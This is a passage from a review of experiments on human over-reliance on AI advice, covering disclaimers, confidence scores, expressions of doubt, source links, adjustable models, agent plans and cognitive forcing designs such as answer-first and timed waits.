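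Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a constant disclaimer improved how people used a model's advice on one of two tasks. Their 400 participants answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, about half of which was good, and answered again. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify it. On the LSAT questions, this group followed bad advice less often and good advice more often than people who saw no reminder, and the ratio between the two rates was significantly better. The reminder didn't improve this ratio for the jars, and it didn't significantly change accuracy on either task.

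The reminder was the same every time, so people couldn't have used it to tell which advice was bad. If the LSAT result isn't a fluke, the reminder probably led people to reread the question and notice the bad advice. Someone looking at a photograph of a jar can't check the advice in a similar way. Each person answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

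Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review 18 studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They see more promise in descriptions of where a model tends to fail. In an earlier study, such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Like a general warning, a description of this kind can stay the same from one answer to the next, but a user can compare it with the case at hand, much as the loan officer could compare an outdated limit with each applicant's loans.

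### Confidence scores

A confidence score can change with every answer, so it could help people distinguish good answers from bad. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system reported high certainty (about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6). But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and its effect depended on the quality of the explanation. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier research in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model but didn't by themselves improve joint decisions.

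Confidence scores can also do harm when a model is confidently wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the cities in photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw an AI system's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

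In the study, overconfident scores raised misuse, the adoption of wrong advice, from 28% to 41%. The system improved people's accuracy by 7 percentage points when the scores were overconfident, compared with 12 when they were accurate. Only 11 of the 42 people in the overconfident group realised that the scores were too high. Scores that were too low did about as much damage, because people rejected more correct suggestions.

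In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the confidence scores were too high or too low and gave them feedback during practice. This time, 31 of 42 people recognised the overconfidence, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they also rejected correct advice more often, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Once they knew the scores were inflated, they also trusted the suggestions less, although the system was as accurate as before.

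Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn to correct for an AI system's overconfidence. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by the system's claim about which colour had the most dots and a confidence score. Participants judged whether the claim was right and immediately found out if they were correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only clue. In the overconfident version, the scores were typically about 88% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones. Participants accepted 62% of the wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten, when they also accepted 92% of the right ones.

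In another version, higher confidence meant the answer was more likely to be wrong (last row of the table above). By the end, 44% of this group still hadn't learned the pattern.

The more hopeful result came from unusually favourable conditions. Someone who used the confidence scores perfectly to tell right answers from wrong ones would have been correct 97% of the time, and participants received feedback after each of the 50 answers. Without such feedback, a chatbot's users have no way to learn that the answers it calls "90% sure" are right closer to 60% of the time.

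### Doubt expressed in words

Language models can also express confidence in ordinary sentences, and small changes in wording have large effects on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Few people would expect "fairly sure" to be much more persuasive than "pretty sure", so a model whose wording is well calibrated could still mislead its readers.

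Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether expressions of doubt reduce over-reliance. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from responses Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

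| Group | Gave the AI's wrong answer | Gave the AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 52.2% | 90.2% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 59.9% | 88.7% |
| No AI | 35.3% | 77.9% |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people accepted about 15 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers, without accepting fewer of its right ones. Their overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%, while the improvement with impersonal doubt wasn't statistically significant. The first-person wording may have had more effect because people who saw it were more likely to attribute the doubt to the system's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% of those who saw the impersonal wording). But people with no AI had the highest accuracy, 74.2%, since they had no wrong answers to mislead them.

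The improvement is surprising because the researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random. Doubt appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so it didn't indicate which were wrong. It seems to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Expressing doubt may therefore help even when it doesn't identify errors, if it prompts people to check and they have a good way to do so.

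Random doubt would be more harmful with a more accurate model. In the impersonal group, doubt reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 67.2% to 52.0%, but it also reduced acceptance of right ones from 94.8% to 83.1%. Because the AI was right half the time, the net effect was a small gain in accuracy. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, adding doubt to an answer would lower their accuracy on it from about 82% to 76%.

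First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), although they rated it about equally trustworthy. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot could therefore have a reason to avoid the wording that worked best.

### Highlighted words

Highlighting could direct people to the doubtful part of a long answer. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For another group in their experiment, Bo and colleagues coloured words red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and about 61%.

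On the LSAT questions, highlighting made people better at resisting bad advice. They also tended to follow good advice less often, but this change wasn't statistically significant. On the jar estimates, highlighting made people significantly less likely to adopt good advice in full. Participants also had a lower opinion of the highlighted advice.

The probability of a word doesn't reliably show whether a statement is true. A model may give "roughly" a low probability only because "about" would have worked as well, and it may give a false date a high probability. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting did reduce over-reliance when people were searching for information. That may be because people can look up a highlighted fact, but not a highlighted word in an LSAT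 argument.

### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources make it easier to find out whether an answer is doubtful, though they don't mark it as doubtful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of links with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. A fictional chatbot answered half of the questions wrongly, and its answers sometimes included a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

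| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal's experiments with earlier AI systems. Sources alone reduced over-reliance by 10 percentage points and under-reliance by 6, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation undid most of the reduction in over-reliance, and people accepted wrong answers with both sources and an explanation nearly as often as wrong answers with neither. This matters because chatbots usually explain their answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

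Although the links made answers easier to check, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When participants opened at least one link for a question, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when they opened none. They also spent about twice as long on the question. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from the more careful ones clicking more.

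Links also made people more confident in their final answers when the chatbot was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for a bare answer). Several people said that just having links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look credible without giving people what they need to correct it.

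Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that could have alerted readers to the error. According to one, more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

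None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers. The contradictions came from only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Even so, an acceptance rate of about 70% is high for an error that simple division would expose. Park and colleagues' participants noticed contradictions far more often, but they were looking for errors.

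Kim and colleagues recommend that designers highlight contradictions. Highlighting them could satisfy the condition in the first table, because in the study's materials contradictions appeared only in wrong answers. But nine of the 12 wrong explanations contained no contradictions, so highlighting would have missed most of the errors.

### Presenting an AI as having values

An interface can also warn people about the system's outlook. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave 149 people in India and the United States two short writing tasks, on topics such as a favourite food or festival. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time as they typed. Before writing, three of the four groups saw a bar chart of the AI's answers to 15 questions about topics such as religion, trust and family, with one group also seeing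 their own answers alongside.

Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI. This share was 20% lower on average in the groups that saw the chart, but the difference was significant in only one group, where the share fell from 36.4% to 23.8%. The comparison with people's own values didn't help.

Even the significant result is uncertain, because the chart wasn't the only difference between the groups being compared. People in the group with no chart answered the survey about their own values before writing, while people in the group with the significant reduction answered it afterwards. Two other groups, which had both the survey and the chart before writing, showed no significant reduction. The statistical test also appears to have treated each person's two essays as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it was.

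Relying less on the suggestions wasn't necessarily an improvement here. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. The study couldn't measure this ability because a suggested phrase about a favourite festival is neither correct nor incorrect. Most of the suggestions were also neutral toward the values on the chart, so people had little reason to reject one phrase and keep another.

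There is some evidence of a different benefit, if the aim is to help people write in their own voice. Essays in the successful group were less alike than those in the group without a chart, and more of them included personal details, such as an elf that delivered Christmas pyjamas. But in the other two groups that saw the chart, essays were slightly more alike than those written without it.

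## Does letting people adjust a model make them judge it better?

Kaur and colleagues' claim that reconfigurability reduces superficial judgments could apply to three kinds of control. Someone using a model to price an apartment might change the number of bathrooms to see how the prediction changes, which researchers call what-if exploration. They might change the model itself, for example by making it ignore bathrooms. Or they might overwrite the model's price with their own. Most of the evidence is about overwriting, and it mainly shows that people are more willing to use a model when they can change its output.

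### Changing the output

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) addresses the opposite problem from over-reliance. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. In the paper's first experiment, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to choose in advance between using the model's predictions for all 20 students and using their own.

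In one experiment, 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, 71% chose one they could adjust by 10 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by two. The size of the permitted change therefore made little difference.

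Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles can't correct much of an average error of 17.5. People seem to have wanted some say in the forecast, even if it was too little to fix a serious mistake. They felt the same way about human advice. In a supplementary study, the share who would use another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41% when they could adjust them slightly.

A third experiment, with 818 people, gives an idea of what the adjustments were worth. Participants made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, then chose a method for ten more. These were the average errors in the second round:

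| Method | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |

The difference between the last two rows isn't statistically significant. People who could make limited adjustments moved the model's forecasts by about five percentiles on average but were no more accurate than people who left them alone, so they apparently couldn't tell which forecasts needed changing. People chose their own methods in this round, and the groups may also have differed in skill. But free adjustment was also less accurate than the unchanged model in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods at random.

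Being able to adjust the model also seems to have improved people's opinion of it. Of those who could adjust it in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. Part of this difference may instead be because the people who couldn't adjust the model hadn't made any forecasts, and so hadn't seen how large their own errors were.

### When more acceptance does harm

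In these experiments, greater acceptance made people more accurate because the model was better than they were. Suppose a model's average error is 18 percentiles and a typical person's is 24. If the share of people using the model rises from 32% to 76%, the average error falls from 22.1 to 19.4. But if the model's error had grown to 30 because schools had changed the test, and nobody had told the users, the same rise in use would increase the average error from 25.9 to 28.6.

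Letting people adjust a model's output can therefore reduce under-reliance on a good model. It can also increase over-reliance on a bad one, though this is an inference, since Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the model's true average error and didn't test a model that was worse than the people using it. They suspect people might refuse to use a much less accurate model even if they could adjust it.

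Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather and the time. 51% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 74% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles.

About half of the participants also saw charts of how each input affected the model's predictions, so the experiment combined two remedies from *Sensible AI*, showing complexity and allowing adjustment. The charts had no significant effect on how many people chose the model or on how accurate people were, and there was no sign that they made adjustment more useful. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants saw the charts only once, before they started predicting.

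People who could change the predictions freely had an average error of 100 bicycles, compared with 128 for the group that couldn't change them. Everyone in the first group saw the model's predictions, while nearly half of the second group had chosen to work without the model, so the difference isn't evidence of good judgment. The model's own average error was about 80, so the first group would have done better on average by accepting every prediction. Still, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Some probably corrected real mistakes, although a few could have beaten it by luck over only 20 predictions.

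### Changing the model itself

In a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared control over the outcome with control over the process. Participants with outcome control could influence how the model's predictions affected their decisions, while those with process control could choose the algorithm or the inputs used to train the model. Choosing the algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the inputs didn't. Having both kinds of control was no better than having one. The study only partly reproduced the earlier finding about outcome control, so the size of that effect may depend on the task or the participants.

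Willingness to use a model is weak evidence that people can spot its mistakes. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which people who could choose a forecasting model and its settings were more satisfied and made fewer changes to its forecasts. They may have made fewer changes because the forecasts were better, or because they were less critical of a model they had chosen. The review also notes that people don't always choose the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. That skill is useful, but it involves judging a model as a whole, and someone who has picked a good model still has to notice when one of its outputs is wrong.

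### What-if exploration

What-if controls are more likely to improve people's judgment, because they let users test how the model behaves. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested these controls on three tasks, with 1,296 people for each. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial in one task, and whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years in another. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

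Some participants saw the model's prediction with the most important inputs highlighted. Others could also change a defendant's age, race or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and watch the prediction change. They could also look up the weight the model gave each input.

The controls didn't significantly improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions on any of the tasks, but people who had them were more likely to call the model's help useful in the two tasks about defendants. They also took about 12 minutes, compared with seven for people without the controls.

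Half of the cases differed from the model's training data. For instance, some defendants were under 25, but the model had been trained only on older ones. This mismatch is a seam in Ehsan and colleagues' sense. The what-if controls were no more useful on these cases than on ordinary ones, though one might have expected them to help people notice the mismatch.

Liu, Lai and Tan also asked participants which factors had most influenced their decisions about defendants. In one task, people with what-if controls were more likely to name race and sex. In the other, they were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name previous convictions, which were a better guide to the outcome. They suggest that the controls may reinforce people's biases. For example, someone who already suspects that race matters could change it, see the prediction move, and take that as confirmation.

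This analysis was exploratory, and race was one of the three factors most strongly associated with reoffending in the first of these datasets. The analysis therefore doesn't show that the controls made people's decisions more biased. The participants were online workers, and judges might use the controls differently.

In a pilot study with 15 people, some barely touched the controls and others played with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." This difficulty may explain much of the result. If someone changes a defendant's age from 22 to 40 and the predicted risk falls, they learn that the model uses age, but not whether this 22-year-old will miss a court date.

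A what-if test can expose an error only if the user knows what the model should have predicted. Errors in the apartment model would be easier to spot, because anyone who added a third bathroom to a one-bedroom apartment and saw the predicted price rise by $350,000 would have good reason to doubt it. Participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study couldn't change an apartment's features in this way, so whether it would have helped them is unknown.

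### A sandbox for child-welfare screeners

Professionals who know their field might use what-if controls better than online workers. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed *Sibyl* with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score much like Allegheny County's. Its sandbox screen let them change up to four factors in a case and see the new score. It also listed what the score would be if each yes-or-no factor were reversed. Workers in Allegheny had wanted an easier way to run this kind of test.

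Thirteen of the Colorado screeners then used Sibyl to review simulated cases. They called the sandbox helpful in 16.4% of their reviews, compared with 91.8% for a list of the factors that had raised or lowered the score. One reason may be that teams in the county usually spent five to ten minutes on a case, including only a minute or two discussing the decision.

The screeners also worried that people would misread the sandbox as advice. The model had learned which factors tend to accompany a child's removal from home, not which ones cause it. If a screener lowers the number of earlier reports about a family in the sandbox and the score falls, this doesn't mean the child would have been safer if nobody had called the hotline.

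Some tests made no sense. The model stored a child's age both as a number and as a set of age groups, so a user could change one without the other and get a score for a child who couldn't exist. Zytek and colleagues fixed this by combining such factors.

The screeners thought the sandbox would be more useful to supervisors, who could use it to review the model's predictions and people's decisions. This fits the tool's limits, since a supervisor has more time to try several changes and may already know how the case turned out. But these ratings are only opinions. The study couldn't measure whether the sandbox helped anyone reject a bad score, because the simulated cases combined artificial factors with written descriptions from real reports.

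### Language models and agents

Chatbots are highly adjustable because users can rewrite a request, edit the answer or ask for another. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with other software, gives users more points at which to step in. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users could intervene at each stage.

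Intervening helped people repair flawed plans and fix mistakes as the agent worked, which could improve the results. But it didn't bring their trust into line with whether the outcome was correct. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Intervening also took considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their changes made the plan worse.

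Users can also influence an answer before they see it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?*, in which 180 people made three everyday decisions with an assistant's help. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install a new lock themselves. Its answers respected those preferences, but two of the three broke a requirement shown on the screen, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that the user needed within a week.

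| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Acceptance of correct and faulty answers rose by similar amounts, so stating preferences didn't help people tell them apart. Some of the rise was reasonable, because people have less reason to ask for changes to an answer that suits their preferences. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraphs containing errors, acceptance was 57% in the group without questions and 66% in the group with them, a difference that wasn't significant.

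Within the group that answered questions, people accepted 72% of faulty paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about, compared with 59% on the topic it hadn't. They also pointed out the error less often (23% compared with 37%). Perhaps once they saw that the assistant had followed their preference, they didn't check the requirement.

Editing also makes over-reliance harder to measure, because people rarely accept or reject a long answer as a whole. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests edit distance as one measure: the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. But suppose one person rewrites 30 words of a travel plan and leaves in a wrong train time, while another corrects only the time. The first person would score as less reliant on the model, although only the second fixed its mistake, so researchers have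 to check whether the error is still there.

### Has reconfigurability reduced over-reliance?

Searches found no experiment, with a language model or an older system, in which letting people reconfigure the system reduced over-reliance. Liu, Lai and Tan tested for this effect directly and found none, and the PatchLens trial didn't measure it. The most encouraging result is that people repaired the agent's plans, which shows that control helps people correct errors but doesn't show that it helps them notice errors.

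In the earlier worked example, the user rejected six wrong answers but could correct only four of them. If better editing tools let the user fix all six, joint accuracy would rise from 80% to 82%. Over-reliance would stay at 70%, because the user would still accept the other 14 wrong answers.

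## Do pauses, questions and forced first answers reduce over-reliance?

Kaur and colleagues' third remedy is to interrupt people with new information. Most experiments on interruptions have only made people wait, answer a question or commit to a choice, leaving them to find any new information themselves.

An interruption like this is a cognitive forcing function if it comes at the moment of decision and aims to make people reason instead of going with a quick impression. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out", and a rule that doctors must exclude an alternative illness before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite medical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors of judgment did. They tested three forcing functions on people using an AI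 system.

### Finding the carbohydrates

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. They then chose a replacement from a second list, looking for something low in carbohydrate with a similar flavour.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing one that had little. On a plate of chicken and rice, for instance, it might leave out the rice. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see the mistake.

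The researchers recruited 260 people online and kept 199, mainly excluding those who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each person completed two sets of 12 scored meals, with a different design for each set. Some worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation, but in different ways:

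- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they pressed a button.
- **Answer first:** people made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
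|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct picks when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI picked correctly far more often on the same meals, so waiting or answering first recovered less than half of the correct picks lost to bad suggestions.

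Across all meals, the forcing designs were no more accurate than immediate explanations. This is odd at first sight, since 19 more correct picks per hundred on a quarter of the meals should have raised the total by almost five points. People must have lost most of that gain on the meals the AI got right. Their accuracy on those meals follows from the other figures:

accuracy when the AI is right = (accuracy on all meals − 0.25 × accuracy when it is wrong) / 0.75

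This gives about 72% with immediate explanations and 67% with the forcing designs. The published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted, so the five-point difference is approximate. It still suggests that the forcing designs made people reject more of the good suggestions as well as more of the bad ones, and there were three times as many good ones.

The benefit was also smaller for the complete task. When the AI was wrong, people chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best substitute 9% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 3% with immediate explanations and 18% without the AI. Over-reliance on the complete suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

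### Why the designs may have worked

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, but only about 44 people tried each one, so the study could have missed a real difference. The designs may also have worked for different reasons. In the on-demand design, people saw advice only if they pressed a button, so any reduction in over-reliance could come from seeing less advice rather than judging it better.

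The answer-first design should protect people from anchoring. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing a model's recommendation. However, answering first gives little protection from a persuasive argument. In the experiments with an assistant that was always wrong, many people gave up correct answers they had already committed to. That assistant argued for its answers, while the meal AI only gave estimates about food.

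Buçinca and colleagues expected people to use the 30-second wait to form their own hypothesis, which they could then compare with the AI's explanation. They present this as a way to engage System 2. The wait could also reduce over-reliance because studying the photograph takes no extra time for someone who has to wait anyway. Under both explanations, the wait helps only if people spend it on the task rather than on something else, such as reading email.

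### Who benefited, and who minded

The researchers also measured need for cognition with four questions and divided participants into a higher and a lower half. For meals on which the AI was wrong, the results were:

| | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher need for cognition: followed the AI | 77% | 57% |
| Higher need for cognition: picked the right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
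| Lower need for cognition: followed the AI | 50% | 37% |
| Lower need for cognition: picked the right ingredient | 9% | 26% |

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't, but the evidence for this is thin. When participants were split into halves by how much they enjoy thinking hard, correct picks rose significantly in both halves and by similar amounts. The reduction in over-reliance was statistically significant only in the higher half, which doesn't show that the halves differed. The gap was clearer for the complete task, where correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower.

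The table also shows that a lower rate of over-reliance doesn't always mean better decisions. With immediate explanations, people in the lower half followed bad suggestions less often but were hardly any better at finding the right ingredient. They more often ignored the AI and chose a different wrong ingredient.

The paper's claim that people least liked the designs that helped them most rests mainly on correlations. People who preferred or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, but more trusting people may accept more suggestions whatever the design. On average, participants were almost as willing to use the forcing designs frequently (3.62 out of 5) as the immediate explanations (3.78), and trusted them nearly as much (3.72 versus 3.91). Neither difference was significant, although participants did find the forcing designs more complex.

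People with a higher need for cognition gave the forcing designs significantly lower ratings for both trust and preference, while people in the lower half rated the two kinds of design about equally. This is surprising if people object to forcing functions for making them think.

### Time before the answer and time after it

The 30-second wait had a precedent in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019), in which Park, Barber and colleagues questioned the usual assumption that software should respond as fast as possible. They argued that speed matters less when an algorithm is helping someone decide whether to grant a prisoner parole than it does in a word processor. In their online experiments, slowing the algorithm's response helped people assess its accuracy better, though that doesn't mean they rejected more of its wrong answers.

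A delay can also make people trust an algorithm less. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) report this effect in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. People may take slowness as a sign of care in a human adviser but of difficulty in a computer. If so, a wait could reduce over-reliance just by making the system look worse, which would lead people to reject its correct answers too.

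The other possibility is to give people more time once they have seen the answer. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this as a remedy for anchoring. They describe a choice between two answers, A and B, as a product of three sets of odds:

final odds = (odds from the case)^*α* × (odds from the AI's output)^*β* × (prior odds)^*γ*

All three exponents equal 1 for an unbiased person, but *β* is greater than 1 for an anchored person, who therefore gives the AI's output too much weight.

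Suppose a person starts with no preference, the details of the case favour A by 3 to 1, and the AI's output favours B by 2 to 1. An unbiased person multiplies 3 by ½, gets odds of 1.5 to 1 for A, and overrules the AI. If *β* is 2, the AI's contribution becomes ¼, the odds for A fall to 0.75 to 1, and the person follows the AI even though the combined evidence favours A.

The formula doesn't explain why *β* should be too high, so Rastogi and colleagues turn to a theory in which people start from the anchor and move away from it step by step. Each step takes effort, so people stop early, which can be a sensible trade between time and accuracy. If the theory is right, people with more time should move further. In the first experiment they did, and they agreed less with the AI's prediction when they needed to move away from it.

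Giving people more time for every decision would be wasteful, since many of an AI's answers are right. Rastogi and colleagues therefore designed a rule that divides limited time among decisions, giving more to those where the AI's confidence is lower. The rule is meant for people such as fraud investigators, who may face far more suspicious invoices than they can examine. In a second experiment, it helped people abandon wrong predictions that had low confidence, but overall performance was about the same as under the other rules tested.

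The benefit appeared when people also saw information about the AI's confidence, so it may not have come from time alone. The rule also means that people scrutinize a model least when it is confidently wrong. Li and colleagues' experiment with photographs of cities showed that people already find overconfident wrong answers the hardest to resist.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Some later papers misdescribe the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that it required people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong, but none of its three designs included this step. The difference matters because a question can direct attention to a particular part of an answer, which a blank pause can't do.

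Ghosh and colleagues tested questions of this kind in the summer of 2025. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying council meeting minutes. For each task, they saw a plan and a draft based on it, both produced with GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or several irrelevant steps. The errors carried over into the drafts.

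After a first judgment of whether the work was ready to use, each group did something different:

- **Assumptions:** people picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a short list or by writing their own answer.
- **What if:** people picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both:** people answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
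- **No questions:** people clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted it as over-reliance if a person accepted faulty work without identifying the error.

Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and no other difference between groups was significant. According to the abstract, the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the results establish only that they did better than the what-if questions, not that they did better than no questions. Asking both kinds brought no further improvement, and people found the combination more mentally demanding than the assumptions questions alone.

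Even the one significant difference is less certain than it looks. The reported effect size is consistent with a test that treated 285 judgments as independent, but these came from 95 people who each reviewed three faulty plans. Someone who reads carelessly will probably miss more than one error, so the judgments weren't independent.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks. They report that, in this analysis, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy and people did better on faulty plans than on sound ones. In the raw figures, that group had the highest accuracy and people did better on sound plans. The most likely explanation is that the analysis predicted mistakes and the paper mislabels them as correct answers. If so, the analysis supports the assumptions questions, but as published it can't settle whether they help.

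A benefit from the questions may also have been unusually hard to detect, because the group without them still had to judge the work twice and write feedback, and everyone could earn a bonus for high-quality feedback. This is much more prompting than a chatbot normally gives.

The paper's results also don't support its claim that people found the what-if questions more helpful, although they worked less well. Ratings of the two kinds of question didn't differ significantly. Participants rated the combination of the two most helpful, although it hadn't measurably helped them. The researchers separately interviewed 12 people who had tried both kinds, of whom six preferred the assumptions questions and four the what-if questions.

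The interviews give a better idea of how a question might help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and realised that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source material. Others reopened the source text while answering, including some who had barely looked at it before. The what-if questions also sent people back to the plan, but these questions were about an imaginary failure when the plan already contained a real one. One person said the question "interrupted my thought process".

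### Questions that come too early

Questions can also draw attention away from checking the answer. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more faulty answers unchanged when the assistant first asked about their preferences. Clarifying questions make people stop and think before they receive anything, but they think about what they want, and there is no answer yet to examine.

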